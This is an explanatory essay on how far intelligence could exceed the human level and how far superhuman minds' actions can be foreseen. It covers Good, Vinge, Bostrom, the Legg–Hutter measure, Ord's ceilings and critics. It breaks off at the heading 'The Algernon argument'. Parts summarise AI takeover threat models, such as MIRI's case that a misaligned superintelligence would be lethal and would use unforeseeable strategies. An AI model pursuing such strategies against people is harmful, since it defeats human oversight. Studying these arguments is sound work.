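# How far above human intelligence a mind could be, and how much of what it could do we can foresee

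## The claim and its history

Humans reason, plan and invent better than any other animal, and many researchers expect that machines will do these things better than humans. Arguments that such machines could cause a catastrophe usually rest on two claims about intelligence. The first, the ceiling claim, is that human thinking is far below the highest level a general intelligence could reach. The second, the foresight claim, is that people cannot list in advance what a mind at that level could do.

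A ceiling here means the highest level of ability that a given limit allows. Physics sets one ceiling, the mathematics of computing sets another, and there are others. Headroom is the gap between the best human performance and the best possible performance on a particular task. It can be enormous, but in noughts and crosses it is zero, because no mind can play better than a careful child.

### Why the claims are separate

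The claim that machines will far surpass people is separate from the claim that nobody can foresee what they will do. The sentence "machines will be so far above people that nobody can imagine what they will do" combines the two and assumes that the second follows from the first. A calculator multiplies far better than the best human mental arithmetician, but its output surprises nobody. If future machines were superior only in this way, doing the same jobs faster and with fewer mistakes, they could far surpass people and people could still predict most of what they would do, because it would be work that people already wanted done.

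Conversely, even if the best possible mind were only slightly sharper than the best living scientist, it could still surprise people. Burglars get in through windows that equally clever householders forgot about, and swindlers are not always smarter than the people they rob. Surprise depends on how many options a situation offers and how many of them the onlooker has thought of, so a modest advantage in ability can be enough.

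The two claims are related, since a wider gap in ability probably makes it harder to list what the more capable mind could do. But neither implies the other, and they call for different evidence. Measurements of brains and computers help us estimate how intelligent a mind could be, and the record of past forecasts helps us judge how well we can foresee what it could do. In *From AGI to ASI*, a report from the AI company Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) list limits that would bind any intelligence: the speed of light, the minimum energy needed to erase information, the time that real experiments take, and the problems that no computer can solve. They concede that it is hard to tell from these limits whether a very advanced AI could cure ageing or restore the climate of pre-industrial times.

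### From Good to Yudkowsky and Soares

Alan Turing said in 1951 that thinking machines would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers", a remark included in the timeline of early arguments in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012). The more influential statement came from I. J. Good, a mathematician who had been a statistician on Turing's wartime code-breaking team. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined such a machine as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could then design a better one still. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

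The ceiling claim is a hidden premise of this argument. Each machine can improve on the last only if there is room for improvement. If the best possible mind were just above the human level, the explosion would stop after a step or two. Good did not defend this premise separately. He also made an early and fairly careful version of the foresight claim. He thought that a theory of how groups of brain cells work together would partly explain the first ultraintelligent machine. But other machines would design the later ones, and he asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" His ignorance therefore began with the second generation, and was more about how the machines would work than about what they would do. He was wrong about the timing, since he thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first one within the twentieth century.

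Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, came to the foresight claim through a problem in writing fiction. In 1966 he published "Bookworm, Run!", a story about a chimpanzee made more intelligent by a link to a computer. He then proposed a sequel about a human whose intelligence was amplified. His editor, John W. Campbell, replied that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it. An author can say that a character is cleverer than any living person, but has to think of the character's plans before showing them.

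Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, turned the difficulty into a forecast about the real world. He reported that writers who tried to extrapolate technology honestly now met "an opaque wall across the future", which had once been millions of years away and was now decades away. He called the point at which existing models of the world stop being usable the Singularity, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He also distinguished two kinds of superior mind. "Weak superhumanity" is a human-like mind running faster. "Strong superhumanity" is something more than that, which he illustrated by asking whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight. He thought most speculation concerned the weak kind, but that the best guesses about the future would come from thinking about the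 strong kind.

Vinge thought more could be foreseen than his image of an opaque wall suggests. A few pages later he wrote that strongly superhuman minds would probably communicate at rates far beyond speech and might copy and merge parts of themselves. The foresight claim is most plausible when it is about particulars, and even Vinge did not hold that nothing general could be known. His readers treated the claim as an open question. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated the essay on the Extropians email list that September, with Vinge taking part, and one of Hal Finney's posts was titled "Are posthumans understandable?" A principle about predicting smarter agents is now named after Vinge.

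In 2006 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), drafted *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter published in 2008 in an academic volume on global catastrophes. He complained that the word "intelligence" makes people think of the difference between Einstein and an ordinary person, when the difference that matters is the one between people and mice. On a scale from amoeba to human, he wrote, everyone from the village idiot to Einstein fits into a small dot. He argued that people who hear "superintelligence" therefore imagine an excellent chess player or mathematician, and forget that persuasion, strategy and the invention of weapons are also products of the brain.

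The picture is a good corrective, but readers sometimes conclude too much from it. It shows that differences between people are a poor guide to how much intelligence can vary, since those differences are small compared with the distance between people and an amoeba. But its range stops at the human end, so it doesn't show how much room there is above Einstein, which the ceiling claim depends on. Yudkowsky's other image, a huge map of possible minds on which humanity occupies a tiny circle, has a similar limit. It shows that minds could be very unlike human ones, but they could be that different without being any better.

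Yudkowsky also argued in the chapter that people predict other minds by putting themselves in the other's place, which works on fellow humans and misleads everywhere else. He cited an experiment by the psychologists Barrett and Keil, who told participants about a superintelligent computer named Uncomp whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the Earth. When participants answered questions about stories involving Uncomp, or retold them, they still slipped into treating it in strongly human terms. Other participants did the same with God, to a greater degree. The experiment tested how people remember stories, not how well they forecast, so it is suggestive at most. Yudkowsky also limited the foresight claim in a way that later writers do not always follow. He held that whether people can foresee what a machine will do depends partly on how they made it. No general method can predict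 what an arbitrary program will do, yet engineers reliably build chips that multiply, because they choose designs they understand.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these ideas to many more readers. Bostrom used the word for any intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, and distinguished three forms: a mind that thinks as humans do but faster, many minds combined, and a mind whose thinking is qualitatively better.

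*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is the most recent popular statement of the case and contains both claims. According to the online supplement *Humanity's Special Power*, the book's first chapter discusses whether there is a practical ceiling on how smart something can get. The foresight claim appears in the book's discussion of conflict. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) recounts that Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to find strategies that no human can now anticipate, and that they compare humanity to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. The comparison relies on both claims, because the modern army is much stronger and the cavalry would not understand how it was being attacked.

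### What AGI and superintelligence mean

Good's machine had to outperform any single person. Yudkowsky and Soares also speak of a mind smarter than humanity collectively. That is a much higher standard, and a claim that is safe to make about Good's machine may be doubtful when made about a mind that meets it.

In a report that Google DeepMind published in June 2026 and has since revised, Genewein and colleagues define their terms more carefully than most. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system about as intelligent as a single human, meaning that it matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, as current systems already are, and to qualify as AGI because it no longer has large gaps in its other abilities.

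Artificial superintelligence (ASI, or simply superintelligence) has superhuman abilities across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest. This excludes AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because each excels in only one domain. The definition also requires a superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on virtually any single problem, and to work perhaps ten times faster or more. If the group had 20,000 experts, the system would have to do better within about a year than they did with 200,000 years of combined labour.

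The imaginary experts may use only the technology and learning available in 2010. Without this limit, they could always match a superintelligence by building one first and letting it do the work, which would make the definition useless. The paper also considers calling a system superintelligent once adding a large group of people to it makes no difference to its performance, but sets this aside, partly because that bar may be higher still. A system at expert level in every field, but no higher, would fall between AGI and superintelligence. The paper places all of these on one continuum, with an idealised and uncomputable agent called AIXI at its far end.

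Genewein and colleagues judge it unlikely that AI would plateau at or near human intelligence, mostly because digital machines have advantages that grow with computing power. A program can run faster on better hardware, hold far more in working memory, and pass on what it has learned by being copied whole. They qualify the judgement by saying it holds at least for collectives and organisations of AI systems. It could therefore be right even if individual systems never get much beyond a very able person, so long as millions of them can work together. It is an expert judgement from a company that builds such systems, and no measurement yet supports it. In the same report, they accept that current methods may reach their limits by the end of the decade and say that nobody can now reliably forecast where the ceiling will lie.

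### What the claims do in an argument about risk

MIRI's *The Problem* makes a step-by-step case for expecting disaster. It first claims that there is no ceiling at human-level capabilities. It then argues that a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, that the goals would very likely be the wrong ones, and that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal.

The ceiling claim concerns how large the gap in ability between machines and people could become. If the gap could never be large, a machine with bad goals would be a familiar problem, like a gifted criminal (or many of them, if someone ran copies). If it could be very large, the familiar remedies might not work. But the claim doesn't imply anything about what goals the machine would have. MIRI's own example of goal pursuit, the chess program Stockfish, shows that pursuing a goal is separate from having broad ability,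 since Stockfish plays relentlessly to win and adapts to every obstacle but can do nothing except play chess. MIRI needs separate arguments, about how developers train AI systems, to get from great ability to bad intentions, and a reader can reject all of them and still accept the ceiling claim.

MIRI argues that hardly any goal is safe to give a sufficiently powerful system, because its developers are not superhuman and cannot predict what strategies it will come up with. The same lack of foresight makes it harder to plan a defence, because planners don't know what to defend against. But it does not support only pessimists, since it also applies to the helpful things a superintelligence could do and leaves no grounds for certainty that any particular feat is within its reach.

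Neither claim implies when such a machine might be built. Machines far more intelligent than humans could be possible and still be centuries away. MIRI's researchers say they would be moderately surprised if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away, but they base this on the recent pace of machine learning and on what companies are trying to build. A high limit on intelligence is also no evidence that present methods can reach it.

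The main dissenters object to different parts of the argument. The physicist Roger Penrose has proposed that consciousness may depend on physics that no computer can reproduce. John Searle, a philosopher, held that running a program is not enough for understanding. The machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence argues that people form deep abstractions because they communicate so slowly, and that machines without this limit may never learn to form them. The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the sustained, accelerating growth that an intelligence explosion would require. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists, regard AI as a "normal technology" to which societies will have time to adapt. Eric Drexler, known for his work on nanotechnology, agreed with Vinge that superhuman machines were coming but thought that people could confine them and examine their results safely. Kraus,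 reviewing Yudkowsky and Soares, objects that intelligence is not the same as power, and that a superintelligence might have to contend with billions of other capable AI systems as well as people.

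## What it means to be far above human intelligence

Intelligence, unlike height, has no agreed unit, so the claim that a mind could be far above the human level needs some account of what "far" means. One formula for intelligence has a definite maximum, but it settles less than it seems to, partly because the size of the gap between two minds depends on the scale used.

### A score with a maximum

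The formula comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who also co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*. Their *Universal Intelligence* (2007) starts from an informal definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds to them. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, the agent picks an action, and the cycle repeats. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and keeps the coins after a correct guess. The player is the agent, the coins and the payout rule make up the environment, and the winnings are the reward.

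Legg and Hutter then average an agent's results over every environment whose behaviour a computer program could describe. There are infinitely many of these, so they cannot all count equally, and simpler ones count for more. The complexity of an environment is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it (its Kolmogorov complexity), and each extra bit halves the weight. The resulting Legg–Hutter score is

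Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where π is the agent, μ is an environment, K(μ) is the environment's complexity and V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect there. The sum runs over all computable environments in which the total reward can never exceed 1. If one environment takes ten bits more to describe than another, it counts for about a thousandth as much.

Simple environments get more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits the evidence is the best bet. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A polynomial also fits the four numbers and continues with 58, but 58 would count as wrong on an intelligence test. Agents that bet on simple explanations likewise score higher under these weights.

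The score ranks simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random does badly almost everywhere. One that keeps a table of which actions have worked does better, and it improves further if it remembers more of the past or plans a step ahead. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores below the agent with the table because it plays one complicated game superbly but would miss the most obvious pattern in any other.

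AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter had defined earlier, is at the top of the continuum of agents. It considers every computable environment that fits what it has observed so far, giving more weight to the simpler ones. It works through all the futures that could follow from each action and takes the action with the highest expected reward. By definition, no agent can score higher. AIXI's score is at most 1, because the total reward in any environment is at most 1 and the weights add up to at most 1.

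The mathematics does not show how far humans are below the maximum score. Legg and Hutter did not know the human score, but suggested that it might not be very high compared with the scores of some learning programs, because much of the brain is specialised for processing information from the human senses. The score is hard to work out for any agent because it depends on Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can calculate in general. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call it only "asymptotically computable", which means that a calculation can get closer and closer to the true value without ever showing how close it is.

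AIXI is uncomputable for the same reason, so no machine could be AIXI. Even if it were computable, working through all possible futures would take far too long to be practical. No real mind can therefore reach the top of the scale, but this doesn't settle how close a machine with finite memory and time could get.

It is also unclear why an average over all computable worlds should matter to people who live in one of them. An agent could excel at everything that happens on Earth and still get a low score, because the Earth probably takes very many bits to describe. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor that justifies the weights.

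The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure complexity. In a language with the rules of chess built in, a program for chess would be very short, and Deep Blue's score would rise sharply. Legg and Hutter expected the choice between simple languages to have little effect on the ranking of highly intelligent machines, but conceded that nobody had found an elegant way to remove the problem.

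### The size of the gap depends on the scale

Even if everyone agreed on how to rank minds by intelligence, they could disagree about how large the gaps are. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, says this problem gets much less attention than the dispute over what intelligence is, and illustrates it with chess.

The difference between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts how they will split the points when they play, with a win worth one point and a draw worth half. If the difference is d, the stronger player's expected score is 10^(d/400) times the weaker player's.

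| Elo gap | Odds | Stronger player's expected share of the points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

Suppose a chess program gains 50 rating points every year. Its rating rises in a straight line, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, doubling about every two and a half years. Its share of the points in games against that opponent almost stops growing once it wins nearly every game. As Ord notes, people who say that chess programs improve only linearly could equally well say that they improve exponentially.

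Measures of reliability have the same problem. A system that goes from 99% to 99.9% correct has gained less than one percentage point, but it now makes one mistake in a thousand tasks instead of one in a hundred. If it became perfect, its score would be 100%, but the average time between its mistakes would be infinite. Ord thinks something similar is true of the time horizon, a widely used measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it can usually complete. An infinite time horizon would mean only that the system was perfectly reliable at tasks of that sort. It might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, and another system might still be much better.

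Even the distance to the maximum Legg–Hutter score depends on the choice of scale. If the scale were relabeled so that an agent gained a point each time it halved its remaining distance from the maximum, AIXI would be infinitely far above every other agent, although no agent had changed and the order was the same. Yudkowsky's picture of humanity has the same weakness. He places the village idiot and Einstein within a small dot, but they would be at opposite ends of a scale of contributions to physics.

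Genewein and colleagues estimate that AI's effective compute, which combines the amount of computing hardware with the efficiency of the programs running on it, grows about tenfold a year. If every tenfold increase adds the same amount of ability, ability grows by a fixed amount each year. If ability is proportional to effective compute, it also grows tenfold a year. They think AI progress could follow either pattern or anything in between, depending partly on how one measures ability.

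Saying that one mind is above another is safer than saying how far above it is, because stretching the scale changes the distances between minds but not their order. To give "far" a meaning, we have to choose a unit that matters for the purpose at hand. This could be the odds of winning a contest or the years of expert work a system could replace. Genewein and colleagues' definition of superintelligence uses roughly the second unit.

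### Headroom and ceilings

Headroom avoids some of this trouble because it concerns one task at a time. Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) has no headroom because fewer than 6,000 positions can arise. A person who knows a few rules never has to lose, so even AIXI could only draw against them.

A task can leave no room for improvement even when nobody does well at it. In Legg and Hutter's game, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. If the coins are fair, one head is the most likely result, so the best strategy is to guess one head every time. That guess is right half the time, and a more intelligent player could not do better.

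But a small change to the task can create headroom. If the player could film the coins in the air and calculate how they would land, they could do much better. In noughts and crosses nobody can improve on never losing, but a player who studied an opponent's habits could set better traps and win more often against people who make mistakes. The rules of a game fix what counts as a move. Business, war and science have much looser rules, so it is harder to be sure that a task in one of those fields has no headroom.

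How much of the headroom a particular machine could use depends on which limits it meets first. Ord lists six ceilings at which improvement might stop:

- Intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, could lose a game that was stacked against it, and might find chaotic systems or other agents impossible to predict.
- Intelligence per unit of resource. A mind with the best possible programs and hardware would still have limited matter and energy. The solar system has one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars, and expansion to the others would be slow.
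- The hardware paradigm. The best possible silicon chip may be far worse than the best computer that physics allows.
- The algorithmic paradigm. The best possible neural network may likewise make much poorer use of its computing power than some other kind of program would.
- Training data. Existing data leave out a lot of what people know, especially what they cannot easily put into words, and a machine may be unable to learn some skills without it.
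- Earlier stalls. A machine that improves itself may get stuck below all of these levels because of limitations it had at the start.

AIXI represents only the limit of intelligence, since it needs no hardware and never runs out of time. Even if humans are far below AIXI, machines made from silicon chips and neural networks might stop far above humans or only slightly above them. Ord complains that people discussing self-improving AI sometimes assume that improvement would continue all the way to the limits of intelligence, and so treat the resulting machine as all-knowing or perfectly rational. A machine that stopped much earlier would be less capable than they expect, and different machines might stop at different levels.

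Some of these ceilings can be raised. A machine that had reached the limit of neural networks might invent a better kind of program, as human researchers might. The lowest ceiling that neither people nor machines can get around is the one that matters for an argument about risk, and nobody knows which of the six it is.

### Whether there is one scale at all

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, argued in his 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* that intelligence has many dimensions, so minds can't be ranked on a single scale and "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. A squirrel can remember where it hid thousands of nuts and a pocket calculator beats everyone at arithmetic, but neither surpasses people overall. Kelly expects future machines to have varied minds, each better than people at some things and worse at others.

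*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* makes a similar criticism of the "linear model of intelligence", the idea that all minds can be ranked, at least roughly, from less to more intelligent. If AI is a strange intelligence, even the most capable systems will sometimes fail at tasks that look obvious. Such a failure would not prove that a system lacked outstanding general intelligence, and an excellent IQ test result would not prove that it had broad abilities.

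This is a strong objection to giving each mind a single number, but the usual definitions of superintelligence do not need one. If one mind beats another at every task, it comes out ahead however the tasks are weighted. Intelligence can have many dimensions and a machine can still be better than people on virtually all of them, just as one person can be both taller and heavier than another. Kelly also needs to show that getting better at some things makes a mind worse at others, and he does argue that engineers always face such trade-offs. That may well be true of a brain of fixed size, but a machine's owners can add hardware, and the machine can use a specialised program for each job.

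François Chollet, an AI researcher, went further in his 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems, and concluded that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that human intelligence is specialised for being human, just as an octopus's is for being an octopus, and doubted that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days. He also argued that most human intelligence is in books, tools and institutions, and that people with very high IQs do not have exceptional control over their circumstances.

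In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky accepts the theorem but denies that it matters. The theorem treats every possible world as equally likely, and in nearly all of those worlds the past is no guide to the future. Even after a thousand heads in a row, tails would be as likely as heads. But the real world has patterns, and some methods find more of them than others.

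Yudkowsky compares several ways of predicting a series of coin flips, each more general than the one before. A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance is ideal for a coin with that bias and poor for most others. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of heads as (heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2). It can learn the bias of any coin, and after a couple of hundred flips it does about as well on the 73% coin as the rule made for it. A person can also notice that the pattern heads, tails, tails keeps repeating, while Laplace's rule would only settle on a one-in-three chance of heads. Solomonoff induction, the uncomputable method on which AIXI is based, would find any pattern that a short enough program could generate. If the flips turn out to be random, the methods that learn need not do much worse than guessing.

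This is a good answer to the theorem and the best defence of the Legg–Hutter weights. In a world with simple patterns, it makes sense to call a mind more general if it can find more of them. But this only lets us rank minds by generality, and we still don't know how far a person is from the best possible predictor.

The reply is less decisive against Chollet's claim that intelligence depends on its situation. Yudkowsky points out that people have walked on the Moon and octopuses have not, although the Moon is nothing like the places where people evolved. Chollet could answer that a whole civilisation put people there, and that a person with no equipment would die on the Moon as quickly as an octopus. Yudkowsky does better when he asks why Chollet's argument would not also prove that people can't be much more capable than chimpanzees. Chimpanzees also have bodies, surroundings and companions,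 but better surroundings would not get them to build a rocket, so brains matter a great deal even if they are not enough on their own.

He also thinks Chollet's remark about people with high IQs proves little, because their brains are not 100 times larger or 10,000 times faster than everyone else's. A mind that needs experience to learn a new skill may not need much of it. If a machine took three days to learn to control an octopus's body, Chollet would be right that it had to learn, but the delay would hardly matter.

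According to Ord, Chollet (2019) has since proposed that intelligence is the ability to learn a wide variety of skills efficiently, so a measure of it should divide what a system can do by the data, built-in knowledge and computing power it uses. By this measure, a program that masters a game after millions of practice games might be less intelligent than a child who learns to play it passably in an afternoon. Legg and Hutter took the opposite view. They wrote that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent for having a smaller brain. A machine's total ability matters more than its efficiency for judging how dangerous or useful it could be, though efficiency affects how quickly it could cope with something new.

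### Faster, more numerous or better

Bostrom describes three ways to exceed human intelligence, which he calls speed, collective and quality superintelligence, and does not place them all on one scale. To count as a collective superintelligence, a group of minds must together far outperform any existing mind or organisation across many general fields.

Speed is the easiest of these to picture. A human-like mind running a million times faster would get through a century of thought in under an hour, but it would still have to wait for the rest of the world. In his reply to Chollet for MIRI, Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers whose brains ran 1,000 times faster, and who had computers but could do no new experiments in physics or biology. He guessed that their research might go only 50 times faster, because computing power would limit them. Speed does not affect a mind's Legg–Hutter score, because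 agent and environment take turns in that framework and the environment waits for as long as the agent needs.

Adding more minds is less dependable. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, won a game against thousands of people who discussed their moves in an online forum, guided by four strong players. Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that people combine poorly, probably because they can exchange so little information through speech. Copies of a program could exchange data directly, and there might be many of them. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if effective compute kept growing tenfold a year for a decade, then for each copy of an AI system we can run today, we could run more copies than there are people on Earth. This assumes that all of the growth goes into running copies of today's systems, and it does not show how well the copies would work together.

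Quality is harder to describe, because all the examples are minds that lack abilities ordinary people have. Bostrom points to other animals, and to people who lack one particular mental ability but are otherwise unimpaired. These cases suggest that more speed or more brain tissue of the same sort would not supply the missing abilities. There might be other abilities that no human has. Bostrom also doubts that having more minds can always make up for lower quality, since an office full of mediocre writers would probably not produce a great novel.

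He nevertheless claims that all three forms could eventually achieve the same things, because any of them could in time develop the technology to build the others. A speed superintelligence, however, could build a quality superintelligence only if human-like thinkers could find the design, given enough centuries. That is plausible, since evolution produced human minds from simpler ones without any thinking at all. But if Vinge was right to doubt that a dog could reach a human insight in a thousand years of fast thinking, fast human thinkers might never find some designs. The three forms would also differ in what they could do at first, and a machine in a conflict might not have time to build a better one.

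### Whether any difference is one of kind

The physicist David Deutsch argues that no mind could be as far above people as people are above dogs. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he describes people as universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that any mind could understand. He compares people to computers. Early calculating machines could each do only a few jobs, but a machine that can run any program can calculate anything a later computer can, given enough time and memory. Deutsch thinks that minds crossed a similar threshold when they became able to create and criticise explanations of any sort. Another mind could be faster or have a larger memory, but he thinks people could make up for that with computers. He considers it little better than belief in the supernatural to think that parts of the world are beyond human understanding in principle.

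The computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes a similar argument from universal computation. Turing showed in 1936 that one simple machine could imitate any other computing machine, given the right program. A person with a pencil and endless paper and patience can do whatever Turing's machine does. If a superintelligence is a computer program, a person could therefore carry out every step of its thinking by hand. A dog could not do this, so the gap between people and dogs is different from any gap between people and machines.

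But someone can carry out the steps without understanding them. Searle made this point against the idea that machines think, by imagining a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without knowing a word of the language. Someone who worked through a superintelligence's program by hand might likewise write out a brilliant plan without knowing why it was good. Deutsch's argument avoids this problem because it is about explanations, but nobody has proved that minds can be universal explainers in the way that Turing proved his result about machines. The main evidence is that people have explained many things, such as how stars shine, that their ancestors never needed to understand to survive.

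The philosopher Colin McGinn holds the opposite view, arguing that a mind can form concepts only in certain ways and is "cognitively closed" to anything that needs concepts of another sort. Monkeys, for example, have no concept of an electron, and extra time would not give them one. According to a summary in The Transmitter, McGinn thinks that our perceptual capacity limits our minds in a similar way, so we can never grasp the concepts needed to understand consciousness. The example of consciousness is not conclusive, because we would also expect centuries of failure if it were a very hard problem that people will eventually solve. People have also formed useful concepts of many things they cannot perceive, such as radio waves.

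Wolpert (2022) raises a more general doubt in an essay called *What Can We Know About That Which We Cannot Even Imagine?* He distinguishes what people cannot find out from what they cannot even conceive of. A paramecium, a single-celled pond creature, cannot conceive of a question, let alone answer one. Wolpert asks whether human mathematics is deeply limited because it consists of finite strings of symbols, like sentences in human languages. He promises only a "partial, sort-of, sideways answer" to his title question.

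The doubt is hard to support and hard to dismiss, because nobody can give an example of something that people cannot conceive of. The paramecium shows that a creature can have such a limit without being aware of it, but this does not prove that people have one, and Deutsch would reply that paramecia never crossed the threshold that people crossed. If there are truths that strings of symbols cannot express, a machine made of ordinary chips would not reach them either, since it can compute only what Turing's machine can. McGinn's kind of limit is more relevant to AI, because an ordinary computer could form concepts that no human brain would ever form.

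Arguments about risk do not depend on settling this dispute, because what people could understand with unlimited time and memory is very different from what they could understand in practice. One modern AI chip performs roughly a thousand trillion operations a second. A person doing one operation a second by hand, without sleeping, would need about 30 million years to reproduce what the chip does in one second. Aaronson's argument would be true of this person, but it would not help them keep up with the chip.

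People seldom have to repeat a whole calculation to understand its result. A good explanation is much shorter than the work that led to it, which is why students can learn in a term what took mathematicians centuries to discover. If a superintelligence gave honest explanations, people might follow much of what it did. But some results may have no short explanation. A chess move can be the best one only because thousands of variations all turn out well, and a person who wanted the full reason would have to go through them.

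People can also check a result without understanding it. Genewein and colleagues mention hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that an AI system produced in a single batch, many of them in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify each step of a proof. Mathematicians can be confident that such a proof is correct before any of them has read it. If machines write proofs faster than people can study them, there will be more and more mathematics that people could understand but nobody has yet understood.

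## Why evolution need not have reached the best possible mind

One popular argument for the ceiling claim starts from the way natural selection produced the human brain. It has four steps:

1. Natural selection favours whatever helped our ancestors leave surviving descendants in the conditions they lived in. Good reasoning matters only as far as it did that.
2. Selection works through small changes to bodies that already exist, and a change seldom spreads unless it is useful straight away.
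3. The human brain is therefore probably not the best possible reasoner.
4. The best possible reasoner would be far better.

The first two steps are standard biology, and they support the third well. Selection does not favour reasoning for its own sake and cannot reach every design, so it would have produced the best one only by luck. But this does not show that the shortfall is large. Selection did not favour eyesight for its own sake either, and the human eye evolved in small steps that left a blind spot where the optic nerve passes through the retina. Yet a single light-sensitive cell in that retina can respond to one photon, the smallest possible amount of light, so in sensitivity, at least, the eye is about as good as physics allows. Human reasoning might be similarly close to its limit, so the claim that it falls far short needs further evidence.

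### Why evolution can miss improvements

In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) offer a way to judge whether people could improve on evolution. They were writing about medicine for healthy people, such as a drug to strengthen memory. Since evolution has produced organs that no engineer can match, they suggest asking of any proposed improvement why people have not already evolved it. They call this the evolutionary optimality challenge. If nobody can answer it, the improvement probably has a hidden drawback. They describe three kinds of answer: changed trade-offs, value discordance and evolutionary restrictions.

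Trade-offs change when living conditions do. The brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, or about 60% in newborns. When food was scarce, a slightly better brain that needed more energy could easily have caused more deaths than it prevented, but people who can buy food all year round could meet its energy needs. The demands on the brain have changed too. Bostrom and Sandberg suggest that hunter-gatherers rarely needed to count past five or ten, and that noticing a predator out of the corner of an eye mattered more to them than concentrating for hours on something abstract. An updated version, *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021), suggests that people today might gain from a brain that handled symbols better, even if it was worse at smells or landmarks.

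More brain tissue would not necessarily help much. Bostrom and Sandberg put the correlation between brain size and cognitive ability at about 0.33, which means size accounts for roughly 11% of the variation in ability between people. A later meta-analysis by Pietschnig and colleagues (2015) found a correlation of 0.24, or about 6% of the variation.

The birth canal is a well-known example of a limit on brain size, but the evidence for the usual explanation has weakened. That explanation is that walking upright requires narrow hips, so babies must be born before their heads grow too large. Bostrom and Sandberg cited work from 1987 for this limit, and Bostrom and colleagues still cited it in 2021. But Dunsworth and colleagues (2012) had argued that birth happens when the fetus needs almost as much energy as the mother's metabolism can supply, and Warrener and colleagues (2015) had found that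 people with wider hips did not use more energy to walk or run.

Human birth is still a tight fit, so something must have kept the birth canal narrow. One suggestion is that a wider opening would give the organs above it too little support. But the canal directly limits only the size of the newborn's head, and a newborn's brain is less than a third of its adult size, so the canal alone can't explain why adult brains aren't larger.

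Value discordance means that people may want things that selection did not favour. Greater mathematical ability could bring someone a better job, or pleasure, without giving them more surviving children. Bostrom and Sandberg warn that if greater mathematical ability reduced reproduction, it must have done so in some particular way, and people who cannot think of a plausible one should suspect a side effect they have not understood.

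Evolutionary restrictions are limits on the improvements that evolution could make, or has had time to make. DNA codes for proteins that work in water, so no animal could have grown silicon chips, however useful. Evolution cannot reach some other improvements because the small steps towards them reduce fitness. Bostrom and Sandberg give the example of the appendix. People might be healthier without one, but a smaller appendix becomes inflamed more easily, so selection may have stopped it from shrinking away. Brains face a similar difficulty, because every generation needs a working brain, so no species can scrap the old design and start again.

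Even a useful mutation spreads slowly. Bostrom and Sandberg calculate that one with a 0.1% advantage would take 9,200 generations, or about 230,000 years, to spread from 0.01% of a population to half of it. With a 10% advantage, it would take 92 generations.

These restrictions matter most for AI, because its builders don't have to start from a human. They can give a machine far more power than a body could supply, use materials that no cell can make, and abandon a design that isn't working. Bostrom and Sandberg are cautious about this kind of answer, since evolution has often done with primitive means what engineers still cannot do with the best technology. Bostrom and colleagues add that expecting to beat evolution will become more reasonable as technology advances. But all three answers would hold equally well if evolution had missed only small improvements.

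### The Algernon argument

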